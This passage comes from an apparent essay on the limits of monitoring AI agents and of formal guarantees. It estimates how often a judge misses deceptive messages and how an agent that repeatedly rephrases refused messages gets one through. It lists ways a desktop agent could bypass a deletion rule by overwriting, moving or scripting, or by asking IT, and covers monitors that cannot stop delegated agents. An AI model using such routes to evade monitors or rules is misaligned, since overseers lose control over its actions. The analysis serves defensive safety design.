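Suppose 1% of the agent's messages are deceptive and the judge misses 2% of those. Then $\delta$ is 0.0002, and the bound for a conversation of 50 messages is 1%, even if the judge's errors are correlated. But as with missed refund proposals, the bound gets worse if preference training makes violations more common. If 20% of the messages were deceptive, the bound would be 20%.

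Retries make matters worse. If the judge has an independent 2% chance of missing a deceptive message on each attempt, an agent that keeps rephrasing a refused message has a 33% chance of getting it through within 20 attempts. False alarms also add up. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of honest messages, it will interrupt about 40% of entirely honest 50-message conversations.

The best reply is to avoid broad terms such as "harm" where possible. Dalrymple and colleagues note that developers can often find a proxy that is easier to work with. The billing office could require that every balance the agent quotes equals the balance in the ledger. A program can check this exactly if the agent has to insert the figure through a fixed field. The hospital would still need the judge to catch answers that mislead with correct figures, and it should report the judge's error rate separately from the exact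 rule, because a single "verified" label would hide the difference.

### More routes than rules

A rule against deleting claims might name only the delete command. The desktop agent can still overwrite a claim with an empty file, move it to a folder that the system clears every night, run a script that removes it, or ask the IT department to delete it. The agent can do this without intending to evade the rule, because if the delete command fails and training has rewarded finished tasks, it will tend to try whatever still works.

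Ferrando separates events that a monitor only observes from operations that it can hold until it reaches a decision. When an agent delegates a task to a remote agent, the monitor may receive progress reports without being able to stop anything the remote agent does. A full log can therefore make the monitor appear to control more than it does.

The engineer can shrink the action space by replacing the command line with narrow, typed tools, whose fields accept only values of a fixed kind. A tool for closing claims might take a claim number and one of six reasons. The engineer can then list every effect each tool can have, and the monitor can read the claim number directly instead of inferring it from a command. However, the agent can do only what its tools allow, and a single tool that runs arbitrary code brings back all the ways of acting that the engineer had removed.

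An alternative is to write rules about effects instead of commands and enforce them where the effect happens. A rule such as "No claim record disappears without a manager's approval", enforced by the claims database, covers the delete command, the overwritten file and the script. Ferrando's prevention argument is also about completed effects, so it applies here as long as every deletion goes through the database's check. The request to the IT department remains a problem, because a technician would delete the record using their own permissions. Some harms, such as revealing a diagnosis in conversation, have no single place where software could check for them.

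### What cheaper proof changes

Formal proofs about software used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the firm Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs start from 239 existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs. They establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 megabytes in a modelled RISC-V processor and Linux environment.

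The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 instructions took around 600,000 lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. Nobody has to read the proofs to trust them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a language model can write nonsense without doing harm, because a small, verified proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

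This helps most with the computational limit. A 64-megabyte input has over 500 million bits, so the number of possible inputs far exceeds the trillion states of the 40-room hospital. A proof can cover them all because, like the train's stopping formula, it reasons about general cases instead of listing states. Engineers could use the same kind of proof when a shield's state space is too large to search but the system's behaviour is fully known.

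Automated proof does much less to supply the missing world model. Claude could reason about RISC-V programs because the meaning of each instruction is fixed, but no such definition exists for how clerks and patients behave. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. The software around an agent is a partial exception, because if an engineer proves that the claims database behaves as documented, that part of the world model can be trusted.

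Making proofs easier to produce does not solve the problem of defining what to prove. Anthropic's project could turn existing tests into specifications because "the program crashed" has an exact definition. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, a response to enthusiasm about AI and a formal language for software designs, Wayne (2026) points out that verifying a property requires having a property to verify. Writing more proofs would not supply a definition of *deceptive* that could be verified.

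Coverage improves when the routes to an effect run through software. Ferrando's argument has to assume that the payment service never issues a refund without the monitor's permission, and an engineer could try to prove this. The proof would not cover an agent that persuades a clerk to issue the refund.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggested in 2024 that machine learning could make formal proof substantially easier, and for ordinary software it has. For guaranteed safe AI, this progress is uneven because the verifier is now ahead of the other two components, the world model and the specification. A verifier can only prove things about the world model and specification it is given.

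### From a mapped building to an open desktop

The table ranks four tasks by how many premises of the guarantee an engineer can still secure.

| Task | Model of consequences | Exact labels | Every effect passes a check | What an engineer can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a mapped building | Yes, if it covers all possible braking and human movement | Yes in meaning, but sensors make errors | Yes, if all motor commands go through the shield | No early entry under any reward, as long as the labels are right |
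| Billing agent with a few typed tools | No | Yes for refunds and identity checks | Yes, if the tools are the only route to a refund | No refund before verification, but no protection against dead ends |
| Coding agent in an isolated test environment | Partly, since staff can restore the environment after a mistake | Yes for file changes and network connections, no for "harmful code" | Yes, until somebody uses the code elsewhere | Nothing leaves without approval, but the approved code may still do harm |
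| General agent on an open desktop | No | Only for a few events | No | Only rules that a single checkpoint can enforce, such as a payment limit |

The guarantee weakens most between the robot and the billing agent, because it no longer covers consequences. It is still stronger for the billing agent than for the coding agent, because a refund is complete once the payment service issues it, whereas code continues to have effects after it leaves the monitored environment.

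An engineer can often move a task up the table by dividing it. The claims agent could read documents and draft decisions in an isolated environment with no network access, and a separate program with three typed tools could submit the drafts. The hospital would lose some of the general agent's flexibility, and a person would still have to judge whether each draft is fair to the patient. But "no claim closes without a manager's approval" would then have an exact label and only one route to check.
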